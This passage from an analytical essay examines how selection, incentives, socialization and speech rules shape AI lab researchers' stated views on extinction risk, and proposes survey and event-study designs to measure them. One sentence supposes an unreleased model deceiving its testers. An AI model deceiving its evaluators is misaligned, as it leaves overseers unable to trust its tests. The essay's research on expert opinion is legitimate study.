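Employees had mostly stayed silent after previous resignations, but this time current employees replied within hours, and several agreed. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" above his own estimate of more than 10%, but added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks wrote that senior staff were the most concerned, and blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the companies' decision to keep building. According to Nolan, Marks said researchers still had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

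Anna Wang, who had moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's sentiment was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path at the current pace.

Drake Thomas of Anthropic rejected the suspicion that all this was marketing. In a post that Zeteo collected, he wrote that he would gladly lose all his shares if that made humanity 1% more likely to survive, and that he expected many colleagues would too. He could mean this and still stay at Anthropic rather than resign as Coxon did, because one researcher's resignation almost certainly changes humanity's chances by far less than 1%. That also makes his statement hard to test, since nobody will ever offer him the trade he described.

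These replies support Coxon's claim that people at the labs privately fear AI, though not his claim that executives soften their language for the press. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, adopts Zvi Mowshowitz's description of the episode as a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they already held privately once they see others doing so. Lichtenberg raises a less flattering possibility, an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem plausible. The replies would then partly reflect new beliefs. Hubinger's reply is much more likely to reveal an old belief, because he had worked on misaligned AI for years, including at MIRI. A reply under a post that tens of millions of people had seen is weaker evidence of a long-held belief when its writer has no earlier record.

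Dario Amodei also agreed in part, telling CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as paddo reports. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), published the same day, quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks and that "We need to slow down." But in an essay the day before, he had written that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on that progress and had objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

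paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh if it made junior staff feel safer about speaking, but it did leave Anthropic's strategy intact. Altman had responded to Leike in much the same way in 2024. A chief executive whose house view already includes serious danger can agree with an alarmed leaver about the danger and carry on.

### Which disagreements were hidden?

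There are two separate things to find out about each case: what the disagreement was about, and whether people inside the company already knew.

| Person | Main objection | Who knew before the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Its leaders |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI wouldn't act responsibly near AGI | Altman |
| Saunders | OpenAI couldn't be trusted to decide alone | Unclear |
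| Brundage | Limits on publishing and independence | Colleagues |
| Sharma | Pressure at Anthropic to set values aside | Unclear |
| Hitzig | Advertising in ChatGPT | Unclear |
| Turner | Too few limits on military use | People at Google, for months |
| Coxon | The race to superintelligence | Apparently few people |

Leike, Kokotajlo, Brundage and Turner had all raised concerns inside their companies. The public learned something new from their resignations, but their managers probably didn't. An outsider who judged OpenAI by its public statements in early 2024 would have overestimated how far its staff agreed with its strategy. Coxon's disagreement is the one most likely to have stayed hidden until he left, though he may have spoken to a manager without DePue knowing. Hitzig's might have stayed hidden too. Saunders's criticism was hidden from the public even after he left.

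Coxon is also the clearest example of someone who agreed about the risk but disagreed about the strategy. He, Hubinger and Amodei all think AI might kill everyone, yet only Coxon concluded that he had to leave. A survey asking the three for a probability of extinction could find almost no difference between them. If people who reject the strategy keep leaving while equally worried colleagues stay, a lab's staff will increasingly agree that the lab should carry on, without becoming any less afraid. Leike and Kokotajlo also shared much of OpenAI's official concern about superintelligence, but they had lost confidence in how the company would act on it.

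### Leavers who still back their employer

Some researchers leave on good terms and say so. When John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research and that a lack of support for it was not why he was leaving. Three months earlier, Leike, who ran the alignment team, had said almost the opposite. The two may have disagreed about how much support was enough, or Schulman may have seen support improve after he took over the alignment work from Leike.

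Brundage advised that working at OpenAI was still a good choice for many people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how that affected the company, but he added that Google had acted "very responsibly". He had recently come to expect general AI much sooner. Leaving gave him more freedom to say so, but he had apparently not been hiding a disagreement with Google.

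Praise from departing researchers can also leave out serious complaints. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and its other leaders. In 2025, his testimony in a lawsuit revealed that before Altman's dismissal he had written a long memo to OpenAI's independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He may have changed his mind by the time he left, and he may have wanted to part peacefully from a company in which he still had a financial interest. His part in Altman's dismissal was public, so outsiders already had reason to doubt that he left contented, but his farewell message didn't show how serious his complaints had been.

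### Who leaves, and who posts about it

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 think it should stop building frontier AI. In one year, 20 of those 100 leave, along with 90 of the other 900. Half of the departing objectors publicly explain why they left, but only three of the 90 others do, because leaving for a better job gives them little to write about. Readers see 13 farewell posts, ten of which (77%) say the lab should stop. Objectors made up only 18% of everyone who left and 10% of the staff at the start of the year.

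Some worried people at real labs also leave without making a public statement. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up". The public knew the reasons of only a few. Some of the others may have left for ordinary reasons, and Kokotajlo, who had given up himself, may have assumed that they shared his.

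People who leave because they find their colleagues too alarmed are even easier to miss. In April 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. One of them, Matthew Barnett, had warned two years earlier that a pause on AI might last too long. The move annoyed some people who worry about AI, but it never became national news. Audience size is a poor guide to how much a departure reveals. Lichtenberg compares more than 100 million views for Coxon's post with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's, and attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centers by September 2026. Leike was far more senior than Coxon and had seen more of how his company made decisions.

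Leaving also exposes people to new influences. Leike went to a competitor, Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, and Brundage founded one that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Each now has colleagues and an organization whose work makes more sense if his criticism of the labs was right. Coxon had no new employer, but the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, according to paddo, and he was on CNN the next evening. Arranging publicity is normal for someone giving a warning, and he had given up shares that most people would have waited two months for. But after that sacrifice, it would be painful to decide that the danger had been exaggerated, and colleagues who stayed would have a similar difficulty accepting that the danger was real.

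## Following the same people before, during and after a job

The explanations for why researchers agree with their employers predict changes in stated views at different times, so records of what the same people said before, during and after a job could help tell the explanations apart. In this table, "no difference" means that recruits to different employers start with similar views.

| Explanation | Before hiring | With tenure | When shares vest | When the employer changes its line | After leaving |
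|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Recruits already agree with the employer | No change | No change, though some people leave | People leave and others join, but nobody's view changes | No change |
| Socialization | No difference | Gradual move toward colleagues | No change | Slow change, if colleagues change | Slow move toward new colleagues |
| Motivated reasoning | Little difference until a job offer is likely | Bias grows with what the person stands to lose | Bias weakens | Private views follow, if pay or career depends on it | Bias fades, unless the person keeps shares |
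| Shared evidence | No difference | Changes whenever colleagues learn something | No change | No change, unless new evidence prompted the new line | Lasts, and outsiders catch up once the evidence is public |
| Speech rules | No difference | Stated view changes at once, private view doesn't | No change, unless keeping shares depended on silence | Stated views change within days | Stated view changes when the rules lapse |
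| Staff influence | Founders and early staff already hold the view | The strategy moves toward the staff | No change | Staff changed their views first | No change |

Filling in such a table before collecting data also helps answer the complaint that incentive explanations are too easily adjusted to fit the results. No single column is enough to tell the explanations apart, though, because socialization and shared evidence, for example, can both change a newcomer's view in her first year.

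### Dividing a gap of 15 points

Suppose that staff at lab A publicly put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, while staff at lab B put it at 5%. We also know what the same people said before they joined and what they say now in confidence. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Lab A | Lab B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 14% | 7% | 7 points |
| In confidence now | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
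| In public now | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

Selection accounts for 7 of the 15 points, because the two groups' private views were already that far apart before they took the jobs. That gap has since grown to 10 points, so changes of mind account for 3. The other 5 come from expression, because lab A's staff overstate their worry by 2 points in public and lab B's understate theirs by 3.

Lab B's staff have become slightly more worried since joining, although their public statements now sound calmer. Someone who compared only those statements with their earlier ones would conclude that the job had reassured them.

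The shares depend somewhat on the scale. In odds, lab A's public estimate is 4.75 times lab B's. The ratio was 2.16 before they joined and is 2.52 in confidence now, so the three parts multiply:

> 4.75 ≈ 2.16 × 1.17 × 1.88

In log odds, selection still explains about half of the gap, but the share due to changes of mind falls from a fifth to a tenth, and the share due to expression rises from a third to about two-fifths. A study of small probabilities should probably report both scales.

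The 3-point difference between the labs is the hardest part to interpret. Lab A's private estimate rose by 4 points and lab B's by 1, and there are at least three possible explanations. Lab A may have seen an unreleased model deceive its testers. Its newcomers may have spent the year among alarmed colleagues. Or both labs may have seen equally worrying results, which lab B's staff found reasons to dismiss. A small change since joining can also result from strong influences in opposite directions. If the evidence justified a rise of 7 points at lab A, but owning shares in the company biased the staff's estimate downward by 3, it would still rise by 4.

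The sum also requires the same people in every row, because departures can otherwise hide changes of mind, as in the earlier attrition example. Asking employees what they used to think is risky, since people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they really were.

### Old writings and new employers

Reading what researchers published before they had an employer avoids relying on their memory of what they used to think. This method suits AI safety unusually well because many people argued about the risk on public forums for years before a lab hired them. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, published forecasts before he joined OpenAI.

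The method assumes that people meant what they wrote, and that those who wrote resemble those who didn't. The main threat is that people who hope to work at a lab may already write with the lab in mind, so part of what looks like selection would really be expression. Using only texts from well before the person applied would reduce this problem. Whoever scores the texts also shouldn't know where each writer went to work.

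People who change employers allow a different comparison. If each hypothetical lab influences everyone equally and its influence wears off after they leave, an employee who moves from lab A to lab B should lower her stated estimate by 8 points. It should fall by about 5 points almost at once, as she adapts to what people say in public at lab B, and by the other 3 more slowly. If selection explained the whole gap, she would give the same estimate at both labs.

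The direction of a move also helps distinguish shared evidence from socialization. Someone who saw an alarming test at lab A still knows about it after moving to lab B, while someone who moves from B to A learns about it for the first time. If shared evidence explains the convergence, views should therefore change more among people moving to A than among people leaving it, whereas socialization should produce changes of similar size in both directions.

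Cagé, Hengel and colleagues used this approach on French television and radio in *Hosting Media Bias* (2024). They recorded how much time hosts gave guests from each political group between 2002 and 2020, and 4,456 of the hosts appeared on more than one channel. Their model treats the time given to guests as the sum of the host's own habits, the channel's influence and whatever was in the news. Among shows with political guests, the channel accounted for around 80% of the differences in time given to the left or the right. Differences between hosts and the tendency of hosts to work for channels that suited them each accounted for less than 10%.

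When the comparison included all guests, so that hosts could also differ in whether they invited anyone political, the channel's share was only around 40%, and sorting accounted for another 40%. The balance between selection and the employer's influence therefore depended on what was measured, even for the same people. That balance could also differ between a researcher's estimate of extinction risk and her opinion of her employer's strategy.

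Journalists in another study kept more of their own slant. Chicago Booth's *The People Behind the Headlines* reports that they kept a significant part of it after changing outlets, and that their preferences explained nearly 16% of the differences between outlets. In both studies, the researchers observed work that an editor could also see, so a French host who invited different guests after a move may still have held the same opinions.

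Mover studies assume that people's views weren't already changing when they decided to move. This is often false in AI. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic because of a disagreement, so we can't attribute everything he said afterwards to Anthropic's influence. Statements from the year before a move can show whether a person's views were already shifting toward the next employer's, but not whether the person had a change of mind they kept private.

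### Exits, vesting dates and share sales

An event study lines up many people by the date something happened to them and compares what they said in the months before and after. When the event is leaving a job, the method assumes that leaving changed how freely people could speak and nothing else that affects their answers. If the invented labs' rules stop applying on an employee's last day, people who leave lab A should soon say 18% instead of 20%, and people who leave lab B should say 8% instead of 5%. Comparing them with colleagues who stayed shows how much of any change was due to that month's news.

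The main threat to this method is that whatever made someone leave may also have changed their views. Someone who resigns in protest may have become more worried that same month, and a new employer soon influences them too. Exits for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job abroad or MIRI's closure of its Agent Foundations team, are more useful. The study also has to center on the right date. One centered on William Saunders's last day at OpenAI would have missed his public criticism, which came months later.

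Vesting dates avoid part of this problem because the company sets them in advance. They also differ between employees, so a study can compare, in the same week, an employee whose shares have just vested with a colleague whose shares have not. Both have read the same news and work under the same speech rules. The comparison assumes that nothing else changes on the vesting date.

Once their shares vest, employees no longer have to stay to get them, but they still benefit from the company's success until they sell. They usually choose when to sell, and those who sell early may already have less faith in the company, or may just want money to buy a house. The end of a lockup is a better date to study because it lets many people sell for the first time on a day they didn't choose.

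The most serious threat to a vesting study is people resigning once their shares vest. If the doubters leave the following week, the remaining group will seem more loyal than before, so the study has to keep questioning the people who left. A finding of no change wouldn't rule out motivated reasoning, because employees know the vesting date years in advance, and a belief adopted because it was convenient can persist after the convenience ends, as Spamann's results with law students suggest.

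### When the employer changes its line

When an organization suddenly changes its official position, researchers can check whether many employees' stated views change with it. This test assumes that the decision came from leadership or from outside, and that similar organizations show what would have happened without it. The main weakness is that the same event may have changed both the official position and the employees' minds. The renaming of Britain's AI institute is therefore a better test than the American halt on publishing, which came amid new worry about AI models.

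The same French study has a clear example of such a change. In 2015 the billionaire Vincent Bolloré took control of the group that owned several television channels. His channels then gave the radical right 5.5 percentage points more of their speaking time than other channels did, where its share was usually 7.6%. Cagé and colleagues found that hosts who stayed adjusted their choice of guests almost completely. But the chance that a host would stay also fell, from 51% to 36%. Hosts who had already tended to invite the radical right were more likely to remain, so the departures also moved the channels in the owner's direction.

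Changes in speech rules can separate what people say from what they believe, since they shouldn't affect beliefs. OpenAI's release of former staff from non-disparagement agreements in May 2024 came close to such a test, but it followed revelations about the agreements themselves, which could have made people angrier with the company. OpenAI didn't release people whose agreements also bound the company. They could serve as a comparison group, because they read the same revelations but were still bound. There were probably very few of them, though, and someone who negotiates a mutual agreement is unlikely to be typical.

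A new chief executive is another kind of change from above. In *Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?*, Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2020) found that employees of large American companies donated about three times as much to political candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. That could be because employees and their chief executive share an industry, a region and an interest in the same laws.

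To deal with this, an earlier version of the study by Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2017) followed donations through 1,023 changes of chief executive. After a change, employees' total gifts to each candidate the new chief executive supported rose by $1,322 on average, and gifts to the old one's candidates fell by $413. Before the change, gifts to the two groups had moved in parallel, so employees don't seem to have been shifting already. The pattern was similar in the 302 cases where the old chief executive had died or left at 65 or over, when politics was unlikely to have caused the departure.

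When the researchers looked only at employees who had donated both before and after the change, the effect was about a third smaller. So most of the shift came from the same people giving to different candidates, and the rest from a change in who was giving. The surveys of AI researchers can't separate these two causes, because each person answered only once.

Some employees responded more than others. When the old chief executive had given to nobody, people who had previously donated to both parties accounted for about 70% of the effect, while those who had donated only to the party the new leader opposed didn't change. If AI employees are similar, a lab's leaders will mostly influence people who have no firm view about the danger and hardly affect committed pessimists, who may leave instead. In a summary of the published study, Fedaseyeu, Babenko and Zhang write that employees whose donations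 didn't match the chief executive's politics were more likely to leave, though they couldn't tell resignations from dismissals.

Donations are an imperfect measure of belief. American law makes gifts above $200 public, along with the donor's employer, so a manager can look them up. Murray Energy's chief executive held fundraisers for two presidential candidates, and 95.5% of employees' gifts to those candidates arrived within a week of his appeals. A response that fast could reflect loyalty, useful information or fear, but it doesn't look like slow persuasion by colleagues.

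Employers' influence has limits. *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (2021), which covers 12,737 American companies, also finds that employees gave more to politicians their company supported. But only 16.7% of employees' donations went to candidates backed by their company's political committee.

### Economists who judge their own bank

Central banks are closer to AI labs because they employ researchers to assess the bank's own policies. After the 2008 financial crisis, many of them tried to revive the economy by buying large quantities of bonds, known as quantitative easing. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková et al., 2021) compared 54 studies of its effects. Every study with a central-bank author found a statistically significant effect on economic output, but only half of the purely academic studies did. The average estimate of the peak effect was a 1.57% increase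 in output. Estimates were about 0.7 percentage points higher when all of a study's authors worked at central banks than when none did.

They also tracked the authors' careers. In 33 cases, a central-bank economist had a recorded job change within five years of the paper, and 19 of these changes were promotions. Among these cases, an estimated effect on output one standard deviation larger was associated with a rise of about half a rank, or half the step from economist to senior economist. The link was no longer significant when the researchers included people with no recorded job change.

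If the link is real, economists may lean toward findings that please their managers. Or they may report exactly what they believe, and the banks may promote those who believe in the policy. At an AI lab, this kind of selection within the organization would make senior staff agree with the lab's view more than junior staff do, even if nobody had changed their mind.

The German central bank's leaders had criticized the policy, so its research provides a small test in the opposite direction. Its economists found a peak effect on output 0.88 points smaller than academics did, while economists at other euro-area central banks found one 0.44 points larger. This is what we would expect if researchers lean toward their own employer's view, but only two of the German bank's papers estimated this effect.

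The main result is disputed. When Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, used methods that give extreme estimates less weight, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Weale and Wieladek had both worked at the Bank of England, and the original comparison included their own research. Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied that the extreme estimates came from respectable, much-cited papers, and that a seismologist shouldn't play down the big earthquakes. In their new analysis, central-bank estimates were higher at every point of the range, though most of the differences were not significant.

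Every central-bank study found a significant effect and only half of the academic ones did, a difference that a few extreme numbers can't explain. But central bankers were somewhat less likely to use the strictest common standard of significance, which would make a significant result easier to reach. As Fabo and colleagues acknowledge, none of this proves that the banks influenced anyone, since people who believe in government intervention may prefer to work at a central bank. Comparing papers that the same economists wrote before and after joining a bank would help to settle whether it influenced them.

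### What a few hundred people can show

The small number of AI risk researchers limits all these designs. If a study followed 50 new recruits at each of two labs for a year, the size of the difference it could detect would depend on how much people's estimates vary from one survey to the next.

The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a rough idea. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 61% gave the same answer after the event as before, but many of the rest moved by about 20 points. That implies a standard deviation of around 14 points. A year in a job probably produces at least as much variation, so 15 is a reasonable guess:

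> standard error of the difference = 15 × √(2 / 50) = 3 points

By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of finding a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. This study could reliably detect a difference of about 8 points, but not the 3 points in the invented example.

| Recruits followed at each lab | Smallest difference the study could reliably detect |
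|---|---|
| 25 | 12 points |
| 50 | 8 points |
| 100 | 6 points |
| 400 | 3 points |

Detecting a 3-point effect would take nearly 800 recruits, several times as many people as Bensinger could find to survey in 2021. Some would also drop out. At Harvard, 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey didn't answer the second, about an hour later. Specialists' answers may be more stable, since only two of the ten self-described experts in the audience changed theirs. If the standard deviation were 8 points, about 110 recruits at each lab would be enough, though people who rarely change their minds may also be harder for an employer to influence.

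Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe an existing panel that surveys the same 339 experts every month, mostly to collect their forecasts of AI's progress and effects. They found only small differences, rarely significant, between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. But the "industry" group is again too broad to represent a frontier lab.

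The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that people will keep answering a panel survey. In it, 264 experts and highly accurate forecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then did so again about nine months later. The second rating was within one point of the first for 74% of them, while 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. If the panel added job start dates, equity vesting dates and a question about extinction, it could begin to test the predictions in the first table.

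Its short-term questions could also help separate shared evidence from motivated reasoning. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If lab employees know more than outsiders, their forecasts on such questions should be more accurate. If they are fooling themselves, their errors should tend to favor their employer. Either result would indicate whose judgment the job had improved, but not who is right about extinction.

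More respondents wouldn't solve every problem, because there are only a few frontier labs and one MIRI. If an incident at one lab alarms all 400 respondents who work there, their views will shift together, and the study will have observed the effect of one incident rather than 400 independent changes of mind. Babenko and colleagues could average over about 2,000 companies. In AI, comparing colleagues at the same lab is therefore more promising than comparing labs, and vesting dates make this possible whenever two people on the same team joined in different months.

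## Measuring views that employees may not state openly

In the invented comparison of labs A and B, we assumed we knew what their staff privately thought. A real employee who suspects that her manager will see her answers may be as guarded in a confidential survey as in a newspaper interview. Survey researchers have developed several methods for getting honest answers despite such fears, mostly to study subjects such as drug use and vote buying.

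Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort an answer only when they have an audience in mind, believe it could learn or guess their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. Blair and colleagues include employers among the audiences people may fear.

A manager could meet all four conditions for a lab employee who thinks the lab should stop. Friends could also meet them for a MIRI researcher who has come to think that ordinary safeguards will probably work. Someone whose manager likes calm answers and whose housemates like alarmed ones faces pressure in both directions. Across a whole staff, these pressures could cancel out, so the average answer could be accurate even if many individual answers are not.

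### Named and anonymous answers

The simplest way to estimate the expression gap is to randomly assign employees to answer either under their own names or anonymously. Suppose a university tells 200 lab employees that it will publish their answers with their names, and lets another 200 answer anonymously. If 15% of the named group and 35% of the anonymous group agree that their employer should stop training more capable models, being named lowers agreement by about 20 points, with a margin of error of 8 points. The same design works for probability estimates.

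The main threat to a comparison of named and anonymous answers is that people refuse to take part. If 80 people drop out of the named group and only 20 drop out of the anonymous one, the remaining groups are no longer alike. The researchers should therefore report refusals as well as answers, since doubters may protect themselves by refusing. The comparison also measures only the effect of being named, so it misses anything people hide even from an anonymous survey.

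The July 2026 statement on pacing AI offers a rough substitute, because signers could choose whether to give their names. The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* made that day lists these totals:

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

Google's signers were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to withhold their names. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, so their staff may have felt safer, but that doesn't explain Meta's low share of anonymous signers. The Hill reported that six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff may have become less afraid since then, or may have found it easier to put their names to a statement their company supported. Neither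 list includes people who were too nervous to sign even anonymously.

### Hiding an answer in a list

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. A random half of them see an extra, sensitive statement. At a lab, the list might be:

- I usually work from the office.
- I have worked at another AI company.
- I have changed teams since I joined.
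- I use AI to write most of my code.
- I think my employer should stop training more capable models. (Only half the staff see this one.)

Suppose the 200 people who see four statements report an average of 2.10, and the 200 who see five report 2.45. The groups should otherwise be alike, so the extra 0.35 comes from the last statement, and an estimated 35% of staff agree with it. If the standard deviation of the counts is 1 in each group, the margin of error is:

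> 1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.20, or 20 points

The true share could therefore be from about 15% to 55%. If another 200 people answered the question directly and 15% agreed, the apparent expression gap would be 20 points, but chance could just barely explain it.

Blair and colleagues use a survey after Kenya's 2007 election as an example. The list and a direct question gave similar estimates of how many voters had received money from a party or politician, but the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had let the money influence their vote. A lab employee might likewise admit to owning valuable shares but not to being swayed by them.

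List experiments need very large samples. With 2,000 respondents, Blair and colleagues calculate a standard error of 4.1 percentage points for a typical list experiment and 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision. Its estimate is closer to the truth only when the bias in direct answers outweighs this noise. According to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, the bias must exceed 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents and 3.9 with 2,000. By the same formula, the threshold would be about 9 points with 400.

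Blair and colleagues compared list questions with direct questions in 264 experiments and found that the bias in direct answers was usually below 10 percentage points. In 98 of the experiments, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate. An anonymous direct question will often also be better for surveying a few hundred lab employees.

But people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14 points across 21 experiments. Lab employees would also be judging an authority with power over them, although a lab can't imprison anyone. The bias at a lab might therefore be larger than usual.

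Researchers can halve the variance by giving everyone two lists of different ordinary statements and adding the sensitive statement to only one list. That would cut the hypothetical study's margin of error from 20 points to about 14. They should also avoid ordinary statements that are true of almost everyone, because an employee who answers "five" to a list of five reveals that she agrees with the sensitive statement.

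List experiments are badly suited to measuring risk estimates because each statement has to be true or false. Researchers could ask whether someone puts the chance of catastrophe above 10%, but they would need separate experiments for 25% and 50%. With margins of error of 20 percentage points, they could easily find more people above 25% than above 10%, which is impossible because everyone above 25% is also above 10%.

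### Answering with a spinner

In 1965, Warner, in *Randomized Response*, proposed giving each respondent a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise. The respondent says "yes" if it points to her own group and "no" if it doesn't, so neither answer reveals which group she belongs to. If π is the share of people in group A, then:

> share saying yes = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)
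>
> π = (share saying yes − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose group A is the staff who think their lab should stop, and p is 0.75. If 170 of 400 people (42.5%) say yes, the estimated share of staff in group A is (0.425 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 35%. The margin of error is about 10 points, which is half that of the list experiment with 400 people but twice that of a direct question answered honestly.

The protection is only partial. A manager who saw a "yes" and knew the overall result could raise his estimate of the chance that the employee wants to stop from 35% to 62%. A "no" would lower it to 15%. Some nervous employees might therefore say no whatever the spinner showed, which would bring the bias back. Setting p closer to one half protects employees better but requires a larger sample, and at one half the answers contain no information about their views.

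### Asking what colleagues think

Employees may stay quiet because they wrongly think they are alone in their views. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold a view but believe that most others reject it. Researchers detect it by asking people for their own view and their guess about everyone else's.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) compared the anonymous answers of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, with their guesses about each other's answers. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. Answering anonymously, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed, even though the man with the closest guess won a gift card.

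A national survey of about 1,500 men found 82% support, which 92% of respondents underestimated. Bursztyn and colleagues worried that men might be giving the answers they thought were expected, so half of this sample answered through a list experiment. This method estimated support at 80%, so the anonymous answers to the direct question seem to have been honest. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the underestimation.

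Correcting the mistake changed what people did. Half the men in the original experiment learned how many of their group agreed. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. The service was chosen by 32% of the informed men and 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives.

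The misperception was largest among men who rarely discussed the subject. If AI staff are similar, the misperception should be larger on teams where nobody mentions extinction than among Anthropic's safety researchers, who discuss it publicly. The burst of agreement among employees after Jacob Coxon's resignation would fit pluralistic ignorance, but nobody had asked them beforehand what they thought their colleagues believed.

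Outsiders can certainly misjudge a workplace. Before Rob Bensinger published his 2021 results, one reader of *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* guessed the average answer at each organization to the question about AI systems not doing what people intended:

| Employer | Guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 60% | 80% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 18% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 15% | 21% |
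| Future of Humanity Institute | 11% | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy | 8% | 35% |

Every guess was too low, and the reader thought their own relative optimism had affected the guesses. The reader correctly expected MIRI to be far above the rest. One reader's guesses are only an anecdote, but a survey could easily ask colleagues to make the same kind of guesses.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

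> score = log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

If 35% of staff say their lab should stop and the average prediction was 20%, each of them scores log(0.35 / 0.20) = 0.56. Those who say it should continue score log(0.65 / 0.80) = −0.21. (The method uses a geometric average, and people also earn points for accurate predictions.)

This can reward honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who wants the lab to stop will usually expect that view to be more common than her colleagues predict, so she expects the truthful answer to score better. The men in Riyadh followed this pattern. Those who supported women working underestimated support for it by about 7 points on average, while those who opposed it underestimated support by 11.

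The Bayesian truth serum assumes a large group whose members start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion is and revise them only in light of their own opinions. It also assumes that each person wants a high score and expects the others to answer honestly. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested it mainly with questions about what people recognized, which are much less risky to answer than questions about an employer. A lab's safety and sales teams probably start with different beliefs about what their colleagues think, and a $50 bonus is unlikely to persuade employees to give answers that could put their jobs at risk.

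### What can stay hidden

None of these methods detects self-deception, because people who have fooled themselves will sincerely give the same answer in a randomized-response survey, in a list experiment or to a friend.

It is hard to keep survey answers anonymous on small teams. If a survey records each person's employer, team and starting year, it may identify the only member of a team who joined in 2021. If all six people on a team give the same answer, publishing the team's total reveals how each of them answered. Reporting results only for groups of at least 20 or so would help, but it would hide differences between teams.

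An employer can also forbid staff to take part, perhaps by citing confidentiality. Those who answered anyway would be unusually bold, so their answers would be weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

### Recent surveys inside the labs

AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. It covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, and how companies handle what staff report. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies, which should make employers less hostile but will limit what outsiders can learn about how they differ.

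AIWI checks that respondents work at a lab by asking questions that only insiders could easily answer. It promises not to collect metadata, but in its FAQ it says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different things, but a cautious employee could reasonably hesitate to respond.

Employers also survey their own staff. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the risk from its Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that judgment relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Staff could presumably guess which answers would cause their employer less trouble. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, about a sixth of their colleagues could still disagree.

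Confidential interviews allow more detail. The writer of The Attack Surface, a newsletter, interviewed researchers about automated AI research and later noted that the July statement had publicly raised the same subject. On that subject, at least, what researchers said privately seems to have been fairly close to what many lab staff said publicly. But an interviewer knows who gave each answer, so interviews protect participants less than an anonymous form does.

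### A survey plan

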